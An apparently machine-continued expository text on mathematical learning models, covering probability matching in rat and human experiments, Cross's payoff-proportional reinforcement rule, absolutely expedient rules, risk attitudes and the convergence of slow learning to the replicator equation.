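One defence of gradual learning is that these experiments used unusually simple situations. Theios deliberately simplified the situation until two stimulus elements could represent it, using few distractions, a strong shock and only 20 seconds between trials. Bower's subjects chose between two familiar digits that they knew in advance. Stimulus sampling theory predicts smoother learning when there is more to notice.

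The all-or-none model also does badly when rewards are unreliable. Calfee (1963) points out in *Long-Term Behavior of Rats Under Probabilistic Reinforcement Schedules* that the usual one-element version implies that a subject will always repeat a correct choice on the next trial, which real subjects don't always do. Psychologists therefore needed either linear operators or a sampling model with more elements for bandit problems and guessing experiments.

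### Rats choosing between two sides

In a typical T-maze experiment, food is on one side in a fraction π of the trials and on the other side in the rest. In the animal experiments that Calfee reviews, the animals' choices depended heavily on whether a wrong turn ended the trial. When it did, animals generally came to choose the better side every time. When they could go back for the food, they sometimes chose each side about as often as it held food, sometimes chose one side every time, and sometimes fell in between.

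In 1958 Parducci and Polt tested 36 rats, with and without correction, on schedules of 85:15, 50:50 and 30:70. The rats that could correct their mistakes matched their choices to the reward proportions on all three schedules. The rats that could not correct them always chose the better side on the two unequal schedules. This agrees with Norman's analysis, in which animals without correction follow the reward-inaction rule. Stanley trained 21 rats without correction for about 15 days, at eight trials a day, and their choices of the better side also approached 100%.

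A reward-inaction learner can also settle on the worse action. Calfee mentions a study by Hickson and Carterette in which some subjects ended up always choosing the worse side, even though the better side was correct on 75 per cent of trials.

Group averages can look like matching even when no individual animal matches. In some experiments that seemed to show matching, a share π of the animals always chose the better side and the rest always chose the worse one. The linear model with equal steps predicts that each animal will match on its own, so it fits these averages but not the individual records.

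Calfee also studied the effect of far more practice. He gave 64 hungry rats 80 trials a day and let them correct wrong choices. The rats first had 3,600 trials with food equally often on either side. Half of them then had 3,680 trials with π = 0.65, and the other half had the same number with π = 0.80.

| Share of trials with food on the better side, and matching prediction | Observed choice rate |
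|---|---|
| 0.50 | about 0.50 |
| 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 0.80 | 0.95 |

The first row does not show the rats' strong individual preferences. More than half of them favoured one side while the two were equally good, and traces of this preference remained after the schedule changed. In the other two rows, the rats chose the better side much more often than matching predicts.

A linear rule can reproduce both averages if food found on the second attempt has less effect than food found on the first. Let a first-attempt reward have step size θ and a second-attempt reward have step size kθ. The upward and downward pushes on x then balance when

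π(1 − x)[x + k(1 − x)] = (1 − π)x[(1 − x) + kx].

With k = 1 this gives matching, x = π. With k = 0 the correction teaches the rat nothing, and x has no resting point between 0 and 1 unless π is one half. The values π = 0.65 and x = 0.85 give k = 0.16, as do π = 0.80 and x = 0.95. A single value of k therefore accounts for both rates, if food found after a mistake has about a sixth of its normal effect.

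The individual trials fit less well. Calfee tried a modified linear model on the sequences of choices, but had more success with a version of stimulus sampling. In this version, each element can be attached to a response with varying strength, and a strong attachment can survive a contrary outcome. The model therefore allows choice rates anywhere between matching and always choosing the better side. It still failed an overall statistical test, largely because the rats repeated their previous choices more often than it predicted.

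### People guessing which light will come on

The matching prediction fitted people best when they played without money. Calfee reports that numerous guessing games of this kind had ended in matching, as the linear model with equal steps predicts. The beta model with equal and opposite effects for the two lights instead predicts that the learner ends up always guessing the more common light. Each left light multiplies the odds of guessing left by some number, and each right light divides them by the same number, so the odds grow without limit when the left light is more common.

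When people win or lose a nickel or a dime on each guess, they choose the likelier light more often than it comes on, and the excess usually grows with the payoff. The linear model does not easily explain this. Larger payoffs might increase θ, but with equal steps θ affects only the speed of learning and leaves the average at π. The model could produce the excess by giving correct guesses a larger effect than mistakes, as in the calculation for the rats. That would not by itself explain why higher stakes should widen the gap between the two effects, since both the wins and the losses have grown.

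The order of guesses is a separate difficulty for the linear model, in which each left light makes a left guess more likely. With θ = 0.1, a run of five left lights takes x from 0.6 to 0.76. Many people instead become less likely to guess left, as if the run were due to end. Murray Jarvik described this pattern, now known as negative recency, in 1951. It weakens the evidence from matching, because a person who tries to make their guesses look like the sequence of lights will also match, without following a linear rule.

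The way experimenters arranged their sequences may explain part of this. Calfee notes that most of the animal studies kept the proportions exact within blocks of five or ten trials. With five trials a day and π = 0.8, the less common outcome occurs exactly once a day. After it has occurred, the common one is certain for the rest of the day, and if the first four trials of the day all give the common outcome, the fifth must give the other. Subjects on such a schedule are right to expect a run to end. Defenders of the linear model also argued that people bring this expectation from outside the laboratory and lose it over several hundred trials. If so, the model describes practised subjects better than new ones, but practised subjects are also the most likely to go beyond matching.

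People may also have a reason to keep trying the less likely option. In *The Influence of Environmental Non-Stationarity in a Sequential Decision-Making Experiment*, Flood reports pilot experiments in which the environment stayed constant but some subjects believed it was changing. Those subjects tended to search more among the poorer alternatives. An occasional check makes sense if a better option might appear at any time. Choices that look like a failure to learn can therefore come from a mistaken belief about the experiment, and a model that stores only x cannot represent such a belief.

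*Probability matching and reinforcement learning* (2013) describes matching as a suboptimal habit that psychologists and experimental economists have repeatedly reported, and proves that reinforcement learning can produce it. If learning is slow enough, the choice probabilities themselves match, as well as the long-run frequencies of choice. The paper also proves that no rule in a class of "quasi-linear" reinforcement rules leads to the best choice in every environment where the learner sees what the other action would have paid, as a person guessing between two lights does.

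## Graded payoffs: Cross's rule and why it improves on average

Under the rules for success and failure, every success on an action has the same effect. Finding one pellet on one side of a maze raises a rat's probability of choosing that side again as much as finding ten would, contrary to Thorndike's law of effect. Economic models need a rule that responds to amounts, because a firm that earned a lot at a price has more reason to repeat it than a firm that earned a little. *A Stochastic Learning Model of Economic Behavior* (Cross, 1973) introduced a rule in which the size of the payoff determines how much the probability changes.

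Cross wanted to describe firms and consumers who do not optimise. In the standard theory, a monopolist knows how much it could sell at every price and charges the most profitable one. One that follows Cross's rule needs to know only which prices it can charge and how much it has just earned. Cross applied the model to a monopoly and a simple market, then to firms in disequilibrium, and ended with a note on rules of thumb.

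### A step proportional to the payoff

When the learner chooses action i and receives a payoff u, Cross's rule changes the choice probabilities to

new x_i = x_i + θu(1 − x_i)

new x_j = x_j − θux_j, for every other action j.

A payoff of 0.5 therefore moves the probabilities half as far as a payoff of 1. If the only possible payoffs are 1 and 0, Cross's rule is the reward-inaction rule. Oyarzun and Sarin (2011), in *Learning and Risk Aversion*, write Cross's rule without a separate step size, which is equivalent to setting θ = 1. The version with θ is now common in machine learning, and *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) classifies it as a learning automaton.

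Suppose a learner chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, θ is 0.1, and action 1 is chosen and yields a payoff u of 0.6. Then θu is 0.06, and the new probabilities are 0.53, 0.282 and 0.188. Each unchosen action loses 6 per cent of its probability, and the total lost is added to the chosen action's probability, so the sum stays at 1. Every probability stays between 0 and 1 as long as θu does.

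Negative payoffs can push a probability below 0. If x_i is 0.05 and action i pays −1, then with θ = 0.1 the new x_i would be 0.05 − 0.095 = −0.045. A smaller θ doesn't rule this out, because a negative payoff still makes x_i negative if x_i is close enough to 0. The upper limit of 1 on payoffs is more a matter of convention. Multiplying every payoff by ten and dividing θ by ten gives the same learner, but limiting payoffs to 1 lets any θ between 0 and 1 work.

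Monetary amounts must therefore be rescaled before the rule is applied, which requires knowing their possible range. Suppose a shop's weekly result can range from a loss of $200 to a profit of $800. Adding $200 and dividing by $1,000 turns these results into payoffs between 0 and 1. The worst possible week has a payoff of 0 and leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, while a week with a loss of $100 has a payoff of 0.1 and makes the shop slightly more likely to charge the same price again. Cross's rule cannot discourage an action directly, but adding an aspiration level makes this possible.

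### Why the better action gains on average

Every payoff above 0 raises the probability of the action that earned it, even if that action is the worst one available. The better action nevertheless gains on average. Let ū_i be the mean payoff of action i, and let ū be the learner's current average payoff, x_1ū_1 + x_2ū_2 + … over all actions. With probability x_i the learner chooses action i, and x_i then rises by θū_i(1 − x_i) on average. With probability x_j it chooses some other action j, and x_i then falls by θū_jx_i on average. The expected motion of x_i is therefore

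x_i · θū_i(1 − x_i) − Σ x_j · θū_jx_i,

where the sum runs over the other actions. Every term contains θx_i. Taking it out leaves ū_i − x_iū_i − Σ x_jū_j, and the last two parts together make up the average payoff ū. Hence

expected motion of x_i = θx_i(ū_i − ū).

An action's probability rises on average if its expected payoff is above the learner's current average payoff, and falls if it is below. With two actions, the expected change in x, the probability of action 1, is θx(1 − x)(ū_1 − ū_2). For success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 this is 0.2θx(1 − x), the same as under the reward-inaction rule.

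The learner never calculates ū or compares the two actions. The comparison arises because their probabilities must sum to 1, so each action, when chosen, gains probability at the other's expense. On average, the action with the higher payoff gains more than it loses at each turn.

Suppose the shop charges either a high price, which brings $600 a week, or a low price, which brings $200. On the scale above these are payoffs of 0.8 and 0.4. The shop currently charges the high price with probability x = 0.3, and θ is 0.1. A week at the high price takes x to 0.3 + 0.08 × 0.7 = 0.356. A week at the low price takes it to 0.3 − 0.04 × 0.3 = 0.288. The average change is

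0.3 × 0.056 − 0.7 × 0.012 = 0.0084,

and the formula gives the same result, 0.1 × 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.52). The shop is more likely than not to move the wrong way next week, because it charges the low price seven times in ten. The average is positive only because the rarer step up is more than four times as large.

The factor x_i makes learning slow when the better action is rare. At x = 0.01 the expected motion in the same example is about 0.0004, a twentieth of its value at x = 0.3, although the difference in profit has not changed.

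With three actions, the probability of a mediocre one can rise before it falls. Suppose the mean payoffs are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and the learner chooses these actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. It then earns 0.35 on average. The second action pays more than that, so with θ = 0.1 its probability has an expected increase of 0.0045 on the next trial, the same as for the best action. Once the learner's average payoff passes 0.5, the second action's probability starts to fall on average.

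The expected motion also determines how fast the learner's average payoff grows. A change in x_i alters that average by ū_i times the change, so the expected increase over one trial is θ Σ x_iū_i(ū_i − ū). The differences ū_i − ū, weighted by x_i, add up to zero, which allows the sum to take the form

expected increase in average payoff = θ Σ x_i(ū_i − ū)².

The sum is the variance of the mean payoffs across the learner's choices. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every action the learner still chooses has the same mean payoff. For the shop it is 0.3 × 0.28² + 0.7 × 0.12² = 0.0336, so the average payoff rises by 0.00336, or $3.36 a week.

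### Adding the same amount to every payoff

Lowering the zero point raises every payoff by the same constant. The expected motion stays the same, because ū_i and ū both rise by that constant, but the individual steps grow. The table shows the same shop with x = 0.3 and θ = 0.1, under three assumptions about the lowest possible weekly profit. In each case the payoff is the profit above that minimum, divided by $1,000.

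| Worst week assumed | Payoffs, high and low price | x after high price | x after low price | Mean change | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of $200 | 0.4 and 0 | 0.328 | 0.300 | 0.0084 | 0.013 |
| Loss of $200 | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.356 | 0.288 | 0.0084 | 0.031 |
| Loss of $400 | 1.0 and 0.6 | 0.370 | 0.282 | 0.0084 | 0.040 |

Suppose we add a constant c to every payoff. When the shop charges the high price, which happens with probability x, the constant raises x by a further θc(1 − x). When the shop charges the low price, which happens with probability 1 − x, the constant lowers x by a further θcx. These effects cancel on average, but on any single trial the constant makes the shop more likely to repeat the price it just charged, regardless of which price is better.

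The difference can determine which price an individual shop ends up charging. In the first row the low price pays 0, so x can only rise, and the shop ends up always charging the high price. In the other two rows, each week at the low price makes the shop more likely to charge it again, and the shop can end up always charging it. The average of x over many shops initially rises at the same rate in all three rows. A profit-maximising firm would ignore a subsidy that it received whatever price it charged, but the same subsidy would make a firm that follows Cross's rule behave more erratically.

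### Rules that improve in every environment

Cross's rule raises the expected payoff whatever the payoff distributions are, and the learner doesn't need to know them. Börgers, Morales and Sarin (2004), in *Expedient and Monotone Learning Rules*, call a rule absolutely expedient if the learner's expected payoff rises from one trial to the next in every environment, and monotone if the probability of choosing a best action does. An environment is a list of payoff distributions, one for each action. Cross's rule satisfies both definitions, which set aside cases where no improvement is possible, such as when all actions are equally good.

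Any rule with either property must have a step that is linear in the payoff. Suppose the step were proportional to u² instead of u. Action 1 always pays 0.6, and action 2 pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, for a mean of 0.5. The average of u² is 0.36 for action 1 and 0.5 for action 2, so the learner drifts toward the action that pays less on average. Any nonlinear response fails in the same way. A sure payoff and some gamble with the same mean have different average effects, so probability drifts toward one of them. If the favoured action's payoff is then reduced slightly, the drift continues but lowers the expected payoff.

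To improve on average, a linear rule must also keep the choice probabilities the same on average when all actions pay the same amount. The reward-penalty rule violates this condition. If both actions always fail, a reward-penalty learner at x = 0.9 drifts toward x = 0.5, and a slight advantage for action 1 does not stop this drift.

For two actions, these conditions leave a simple family of rules. If the learner chooses action i and receives u, then

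new x_i = x_i + (1 − x_i)(g + hu).

The numbers g and h can depend on the current choice probabilities, but they must be the same whichever action the learner chose. Cross's rule is the case g = 0 and h = θ. For any rule of this form, the expected change in x is hx(1 − x)(ū_1 − ū_2), so the rule improves on average in every environment if h is positive. g cancels out of the average for the same reason that a constant added to every payoff does.

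Börgers and colleagues proved that with two actions one absolutely expedient rule dominates all the others. The formula shows that expected motion grows with h, so the best rule has the largest h that keeps every probability between 0 and 1. At x = 0.5, a payoff of 1 can raise the chosen action's probability no higher than 1, and a payoff of 0 can lower it no further than 0. The straight line between these limits makes the new probability equal to the payoff, so g = −1 and h = 2. Cross's rule reaches only h = 1, even with its largest step size, so the best rule improves twice as fast there.

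For other values of x, the largest possible h is 1 divided by the larger of x and 1 − x, and the expected motion is ū_1 − ū_2 times the smaller of x and 1 − x. At x = 0.3, with ū_1 = 0.8 and ū_2 = 0.4, the best rule raises x by an average of 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, compared with 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.084 for Cross's rule with θ = 1. The best rule does better because it lowers the probability of an action that produces a low payoff (below 0.3 in this example), whereas Cross's rule only encourages that action less.

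With three or more actions, a payoff from one action can affect the others to different degrees. Let h_ij be the fraction of action i's probability that each unit of payoff from action j takes away. The expected motion of x_i is then

x_i Σ x_jh_ij(ū_i − ū_j),

where the sum again runs over the other actions. In Cross's rule every h_ij equals θ, and the formula reduces to θx_i(ū_i − ū). If every h_ij is positive, the rule is monotone, because the best action gains from the comparison with every worse one.

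A rule can also be absolutely expedient without being monotone. Suppose a learner regards actions 1 and 2 as similar, so that a good payoff from either one slightly raises the probability of the other. This makes h_12 and h_21 negative in the formula. Suppose they equal −0.25θ, the remaining strengths equal θ, and the learner chooses each of three actions with probability 1/3. If the mean payoffs are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.55, action 1 is the best, but its probability falls by about 0.006θ per trial because action 2's poor payoffs do little to raise it. Action 3 gains 0.033θ, mostly from action 2, and the learner's expected payoff still rises by about 0.009θ.

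Börgers and colleagues gave necessary conditions and sufficient conditions for a rule to be absolutely expedient, but no condition that was both. Oyarzun (2014), in *A note on absolutely expedient learning rules*, found one by writing the expected change in expected payoff as a quadratic form, an expression built from squares and products of the differences in mean payoff. Standard linear algebra can then be used to check whether this expression can ever be negative. For Cross's rule, the quadratic form is the variance formula above, which contains only squares with positive weights.

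In *Absolutely expedient imitative behavior*, Morales (2003) asks the same question about a learner who also sees what others facing the same problem have chosen. There too, absolute expediency requires the change in the probability of the chosen action to be proportional to a difference in payoffs. Börgers and colleagues found that all the rules with either of their two properties are related to the replicator equation, and that Cross's rule is the most directly related because it weights every comparison equally.

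### What improvement over one trial does not guarantee

The best two-action rule can perform badly in the long run. In the running example, the success probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and the learner starts at x = 0.5. Under this rule, the new probability of the chosen action equals its payoff, 1 or 0. A success makes the learner certain to repeat the action it just tried, and a failure makes it certain to choose the other one. After one trial it therefore always chooses the same action, whatever payoffs follow.

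The learner commits to action 1 with probability 0.6, because it does so if it tries action 1 and succeeds (0.3) or tries action 2 and fails (0.3). Its expected success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.52 in one trial, the largest rise any absolutely expedient rule could achieve from this starting point, and then stays there. Cross's rule with θ = 0.1 raises x by an average of only 0.005 on the first trial but ends up on the better action much more often.

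Oyarzun and Ruf (2012), in *Convergence in Models with Bounded Expected Relative Hazard Rates*, point out that the analysis of Börgers and colleagues covers only the change from one period to the next, not long-run behavior. They compare the choice probability to the share of a population that has adopted a new technology. If that share always grew at its average rate, everyone would eventually adopt. When growth is random, people may abandon the technology before it has spread. Oyarzun and Ruf prove that small steps make this failure unlikely for the whole class of rules, and that steps that shrink at a suitable rate prevent it.

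A learner whose rule must improve its expected payoff in every environment also can never return to an action it has abandoned. As Oyarzun and Sarin note, this follows from the condition that probabilities stay the same on average when all actions are equally good. An action with probability 0 cannot lose probability, so if some payoffs restored it, its average change would be positive. The rule must therefore always leave it at 0. A learner could avoid this by trying every action occasionally, but those trials would lower its expected payoff in environments where the abandoned action is worse.

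Some rules that fail the one-trial test do well over many trials. A learner might keep a score for each action, average in each new payoff, and choose actions in proportion to their scores. If its scores are 0.3 and 0.7 but both actions always pay 0.5, trying action 1 raises the lower score and trying action 2 lowers the higher one, so either choice makes action 1 more likely. If action 1 pays 0.49 instead, the same shift lowers the learner's expected payoff. But the learner is correcting its early scores, which will help it later. Oyarzun and Sarin observe that if such a learner favours the highest score strongly enough but keeps trying every action, it chooses the best action with high probability in the long run. A rule that always improves on the next trial cannot make corrections that require a temporary loss.

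### Curved responses and attitudes to risk

The argument for a straight-line response assumed the learner should maximise its average payoff. But a person might prefer a safe income to a gamble with a slightly higher mean. Economists usually describe this preference with expected utility theory, in which a person assigns a utility to each amount of money and picks the option with the highest average utility. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, the utility curve is concave and the person is averse to risk. The theory assumes the person knows the odds or has beliefs about them. Oyarzun and Sarin ask how someone with no such knowledge or beliefs could come to make the same choices.

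A simple way to produce this behaviour is to replace the payoff u in Cross's rule with a function v(u) that rises from 0 to 1. The expected motion then depends on each action's average v(u) instead of its average u. With v(u) = √u, choosing an action whose payoff is always 0.5 raises its probability by 0.707θ times the remaining distance to 1. If the payoff is instead 0 or 1 with equal probability, the increase is θ times that distance half the time and zero otherwise, an average of 0.5θ times the distance. Both actions have the same mean payoff, but probability drifts toward the safe one.

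The learner still drifts toward the safe action if that action pays only 0.3, because √0.3 is 0.548. By moving toward safety, it then gives up an average of 0.2 per trial. Probability drifts toward the gamble only when the safe payoff falls below 0.25. The drift toward safety occurs because a large payoff has less effect on the learner, in proportion, than a small one. The learner does not dislike risk in any psychological sense, and it holds no beliefs about the odds. Under the earlier rule with u², large payoffs have a disproportionately large effect, so the learner drifts toward gambles.

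Curvature has no effect if the only payoffs are 0 and 1, because a straight line can always join two points. The rules for success and failure therefore cannot represent an attitude to risk, which requires intermediate payoffs.

Oyarzun and Sarin characterise all the rules that never, on average, move probability away from the safest action, whatever the environment. The safest action is one that every risk-averse person who knew the odds would find at least as good as the others. Such a rule must leave the choice probabilities unchanged on average when all actions always pay the same amount. It must also make the probability of each unchosen action a convex function of the payoff, so that it falls steeply at first and then more gently. The probability of the chosen action is then concave, because the probabilities add up to 1. Cross's original rule is a borderline case because it is linear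 in the payoff, and a linear function is both concave and convex. When the mean payoffs are equal, it therefore moves probability neither toward safe actions nor away from them on average.

Under fairly mild conditions, this average tendency also affects long-run choices. Oyarzun and Sarin prove that for any continuous utility function v, there is a learning rule that settles with high probability on an action that maximises expected utility, provided its steps are small enough. One example is Cross's rule with u replaced by v(u). They do not offer this result as an explanation of how people choose between gambles with known odds.

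A learning rule can also respond concavely to gains without containing a utility function. Oyarzun and Sarin analyse a rule that James March proposed in 1996, in which a gain of u multiplies the gap between the chosen action's probability and 1 by (1 − α)^u, where α is between 0 and 1. This applies Bush and Mosteller's linear operator for success once for each unit of gain. With α = 0.5, a gain of 1 raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.75, and a gain of 2 raises it to 0.875, so the second unit adds half as much as the first.

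If the learner receives a sure gain of 1, its probability of repeating the action becomes 0.75. If it takes a gamble that pays 0 or 2 with equal probability, that probability averages 0.6875. March's rule therefore favours safe gains. With small enough steps, the learner ends up, with high probability, making the same choices as a person whose utility function is −(1 − α)^u. The standard measure of that person's risk aversion is ln(1/(1 − α)), which is 0.11 for α = 0.1 and 0.69 for α = 0.5, so learners who respond more strongly to each gain are more averse to risk.

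## How small steps turn Cross's rule into the replicator equation

Under Cross's rule, the probability of action i changes by an average of θx_i(ū_i − ū) on each trial. Dividing this by θ gives the right-hand side of the replicator equation,

dx_i/dt = x_i(ū_i − ū),

which comes from biology and describes how competing types change their shares of a population. The match does not yet show that a learner behaves like a population, because chance often moves a single learner the other way. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, proved that this randomness becomes negligible over any limited stretch of time if θ is small enough.

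### Shares in a growing population

Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, imagine individuals who each use one strategy for life and pass it on to their offspring. Let n_i be the number of individuals of type i, and suppose that this number grows at rate r_i. The whole population N then grows at the average rate r̄. Differentiating the share s_i = n_i/N gives

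ds_i/dt = s_i(r_i − r̄).

Taylor and Jonker then set each type's growth rate equal to its payoff, which gives the replicator equation. The payoffs in their games can depend on the current mix of types, because the individuals play against one another.

Suppose two types start with 100 individuals each and grow at constant rates of 0.6 and 0.4. After 10 units of time there are about 40,300 of the first type and 5,500 of the second, so the first type's share has risen from 50 to 88 per cent. Lowering both growth rates by 1 would make both types die out, but their shares would follow the same course, because only the difference between the rates affects them.

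If generations are separate and each individual of type i leaves 1 + r_i individuals in the next generation, the share of type i changes by s_i(r_i − r̄)/(1 + r̄). In the example, the first type's share rises from 0.5 to 0.533 in one generation. The expected change under Cross's rule is not divided by 1 + r̄. It is exactly the change produced by applying Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation numerically, to the replicator equation with a step of length θ.

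Taylor's *Evolutionarily stable strategies with two types of player* (1979) extended the theory to games between two kinds of player, such as males and females deciding whether to desert a mate. Each kind has its own strategies, and the payoff of any strategy depends on the mix of strategies in both groups, so there is one replicator equation for each group. Börgers and Sarin needed this version because two people learning to play a game against each other usually have different actions and payoffs.

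### One learner in place of a population

Taylor and Jonker already allowed for a reading without births and deaths, in which individuals switch to strategies that are doing well. Börgers and Sarin went further and replaced the whole population with one individual:

| Population | Learner following Cross's rule |
|---|---|
| Share of type i | Choice probability x_i |
| Growth rate of type i | Mean payoff ū_i of action i |
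| Average growth rate | Learner's current average payoff ū |
| Extinct type | Action with probability 0 |
| Second population | Another learner in the same game |
| Time t | Number of trials multiplied by θ |

Börgers and Sarin present this as a non-biological interpretation of evolutionary game theory. The psychologist Frank Norman, who had analysed the linear models in the 1960s, turned to genetics in the 1970s because geneticists took more interest in this kind of mathematics than psychologists did. In notes on his book *Markov Processes and Learning Models*, he compares an individual's state of learning to the proportion of a gene variant in a population.

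In a population of billions, random differences between individuals largely cancel out. A learner takes one action per trial, so its luck can average out only over many trials. A small step size θ therefore serves the same purpose as a large population in biology, because it lets many trials pass before the learner's action probabilities change much.

### Why the randomness shrinks

The argument depends on measuring time as the number of trials multiplied by θ. One unit of time is then 10 trials if θ is 0.1, and 1,000 trials if θ is 0.001.

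In the running example, an average trial at x = 0.5 raises x by 0.05θ. One unit of time contains 1/θ trials, so the total drift over that time is about 0.05 for any θ.

The random part of the change, by contrast, shrinks with θ. A single trial moves x up by 0.5θ with probability 0.3, down by 0.5θ with probability 0.2, and otherwise leaves it unchanged, so the variance of the change is 0.1225θ². Each trial's deviation from the average change has a mean of zero, whatever came before, so the deviations are uncorrelated and their variances add up. Over 1/θ trials the total variance is about 0.1225θ. Dividing θ by ten gives ten times as many trials, each with a hundredth of the variance, so the total falls to a tenth.

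| θ | Trials per unit of time | Drift of x | Standard deviation of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.035 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.011 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.0035 |

These figures assume that x stays near 0.5. At θ = 0.1, the standard deviation is about twice the drift. At θ = 0.0001, the drift is fourteen times the standard deviation. The same reasoning works for any number of actions with payoffs between 0 and 1, because the variance of one step in any x_i is at most θ²/4, so the variance accumulated over a time t is at most θt/4.

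An early error due to chance can grow, because it moves the learner to a different x, where the drift is different. In the running example, the drift at two values of x differs by at most 0.2 times the distance between them. This limits the growth of an error over time t to a factor of e^(0.2t), or about 7.4 at t = 10. The factor does not depend on θ, so a small enough θ still makes the final error as small as desired.

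At t = 100 the same factor is nearly 500 million. The bound is very loose here, since learners close to x = 1 tend to come together again, but it shows why we fix t before shrinking θ in the proof.

### What Börgers and Sarin proved

The economist Thomas Norman (not the psychologist Frank Norman) gives the theorem with all its conditions in *Pigouvian Algorithmic Platform Design* (2023). Two players repeatedly play a game with finitely many actions and payoffs between 0 and 1. Both follow Cross's rule with step size θ, and their starting probabilities do not depend on θ. As θ goes to zero and the number of trials n grows so that θn approaches a finite time t, the choice probabilities after n trials converge in probability to the solution of the two-population replicator equation at time t.

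Convergence in probability means that, for any margin of error, the chance of missing the solution by more than that margin goes to zero as θ shrinks. Individual learners can still miss by more. In the running example at t = 10, roughly one learner in twenty is more than 0.1 away from the solution when θ = 0.01, and almost none are when θ = 0.001.

Although the theorem is about two learners, it also covers a bandit problem like the running example. Suppose the opponent starts by playing A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and always receives a payoff of 0, so these probabilities never change. If action 1 succeeds only against A and action 2 only against B, the first player faces success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

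Small steps would turn many other learning rules into differential equations too, but not always into this one. The limit depends on the rule's expected motion. For the reward-penalty rule, the expected motion divided by θ is

x(1 − x)(c₂ − c₁) + c₂(1 − x)² − c₁x²,

where c₁ and c₂ are the failure probabilities of the two actions. The first term is the replicator equation again, since c₂ − c₁ is the difference in success probabilities. The other two come from the steps that follow failures, and they pull the learner back toward the rest point at 0.6. A working-paper version by Börgers and Sarin describes a similar mixture for Bush and Mosteller's models more generally. When certain conditions fail, the replicator equation still forms part of the limit, but a second effect joins it, which they call probability matching.

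### Solving the equation for two actions

With two actions and a constant payoff difference d = ū_1 − ū_2, the replicator equation becomes dx/dt = dx(1 − x), where the d on the right is the payoff difference. The odds of choosing action 1, x/(1 − x), then grow exponentially at rate d, just as the ratio between two growing types does. Turning the odds back into a probability gives

x(t) = x/(x + (1 − x)e^(−dt)),

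where x on the right-hand side is the starting value.

In the running example, x = 0.5 and d = 0.2. At t = 10 the formula gives 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or about 0.88, the same as the share of the faster-growing type in the earlier example. Reaching t = 10 takes 1,000 trials with θ = 0.01, or 100 trials with θ = 0.1.

The curve is S-shaped. A learner that starts at x = 0.01 needs about 23 units of time to reach 0.5 and another 23 to reach 0.99. With θ = 0.01, it takes about 2,300 trials to reach the point where it chooses the better action half the time.

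With more actions and constant mean payoffs, each x_i(t) is proportional to its starting value times e^(ū_i t). In the earlier example, with payoffs of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 and starting probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the second action's probability reaches its peak of 0.38 at about t = 3, when the other two are each 0.31.

The solution also gives the loss from learning slowly. The best action's probability grows at a proportional rate of ū_best − ū, which is the learner's loss per trial. Adding up these losses along the whole curve gives a total regret of ln(1/x_best)/θ, where x_best is the best action's starting probability. From x_best = 0.5, this is 69 successes if θ is 0.01 and 693 if θ is 0.001. The payoff difference doesn't affect this total, because a larger difference increases the loss per trial but also speeds up learning. Smaller steps follow the equation more closely but increase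 total regret. Actual regret is higher, since this calculation leaves out learners that settle on the worse action.

### Large steps and small steps compared

The decimals of π can serve as random numbers for a small simulation of the running example. Each trial uses three digits. The first two form a number from 00 to 99, and the learner takes action 1 if this number is below 100x. Action 1 succeeds if the third digit is from 0 to 5, and action 2 succeeds if it is from 0 to 3.

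With θ = 0.5, reaching t = 10 takes only 20 trials, so the first 300 decimals are enough for five learners. Three of them finish with x above 0.999, one at 0.10 and one at 0.004. None is near the 0.88 that the replicator equation predicts. The fifth learner succeeded with action 1 on its first two trials, which raised x to 0.875. The learner that finished at 0.004 chose action 2 on its first two trials and succeeded on the second.

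The same 300 digits can instead be used to simulate one learner with θ = 0.1 for 100 trials. The table compares this learner with the equation and with the range that, by a normal approximation, contains about two thirds of learners with θ = 0.01.

| Time | Replicator equation | One learner, θ = 0.1 | Two thirds of learners, θ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.63 to 0.75 |
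| 6 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.71 to 0.83 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.77 to 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.83 to 0.93 |

For the learner with θ = 0.1, seven of the first eleven trials happened to be successes with action 2. It spent most of the run below its starting point and recovered only in the last 20 trials. With θ = 0.01, such a start would hardly matter, because seven successes with action 2 would lower x by only about 0.03.

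How small θ must be also depends on how much the actions' payoffs differ. If the success probabilities are 0.505 and 0.495 instead of 0.6 and 0.4, the payoff difference is 0.01, and the equation takes 200 units of time to bring x from 0.5 to 0.88. With θ = 0.01, that is 20,000 trials. Over that many trials, chance alone would give x a standard deviation of 0.40 if the two actions were equal, so a step size of 0.01 is small enough for a payoff difference of 0.2 but too large for one of 0.01.

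Frank Norman (1971), in *Slow Learning with Small Drift in Two-Absorbing-Barrier Models*, studied this case by letting the difference between the actions shrink in proportion to θ, so that both the drift and the variance of a trial are of order θ². x hardly moves over a number of trials proportional to 1/θ, but it moves a long way over a number proportional to 1/θ², and the randomness remains however small θ becomes. The limit is a diffusion, a continuous path that keeps changing direction at random, instead of a smooth curve.

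### The infinite future

In the running example, x converges to 1 under the replicator equation from any starting point above 0, but a learner with a fixed θ may settle at 0. This is consistent with the theorem, which compares the two only at a time chosen in advance.

Frank Norman proved that the chance of settling on the worse action goes to zero as θ does, so the two accounts give the same result in the limit here, although they differ for every learner with a positive step size.

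When both actions are equally good, they disagree even in the limit. The replicator equation then says that x never changes, so a learner that starts at 0.5 stays there. A real learner wanders until it settles on one action or the other. If both actions succeed half the time, the variance of x after n trials is exactly 0.25[1 − (1 − θ²/2)^n], which gives the following standard deviations:

| θ | t = 10 | t = 1,000 | t = 100,000 |
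|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
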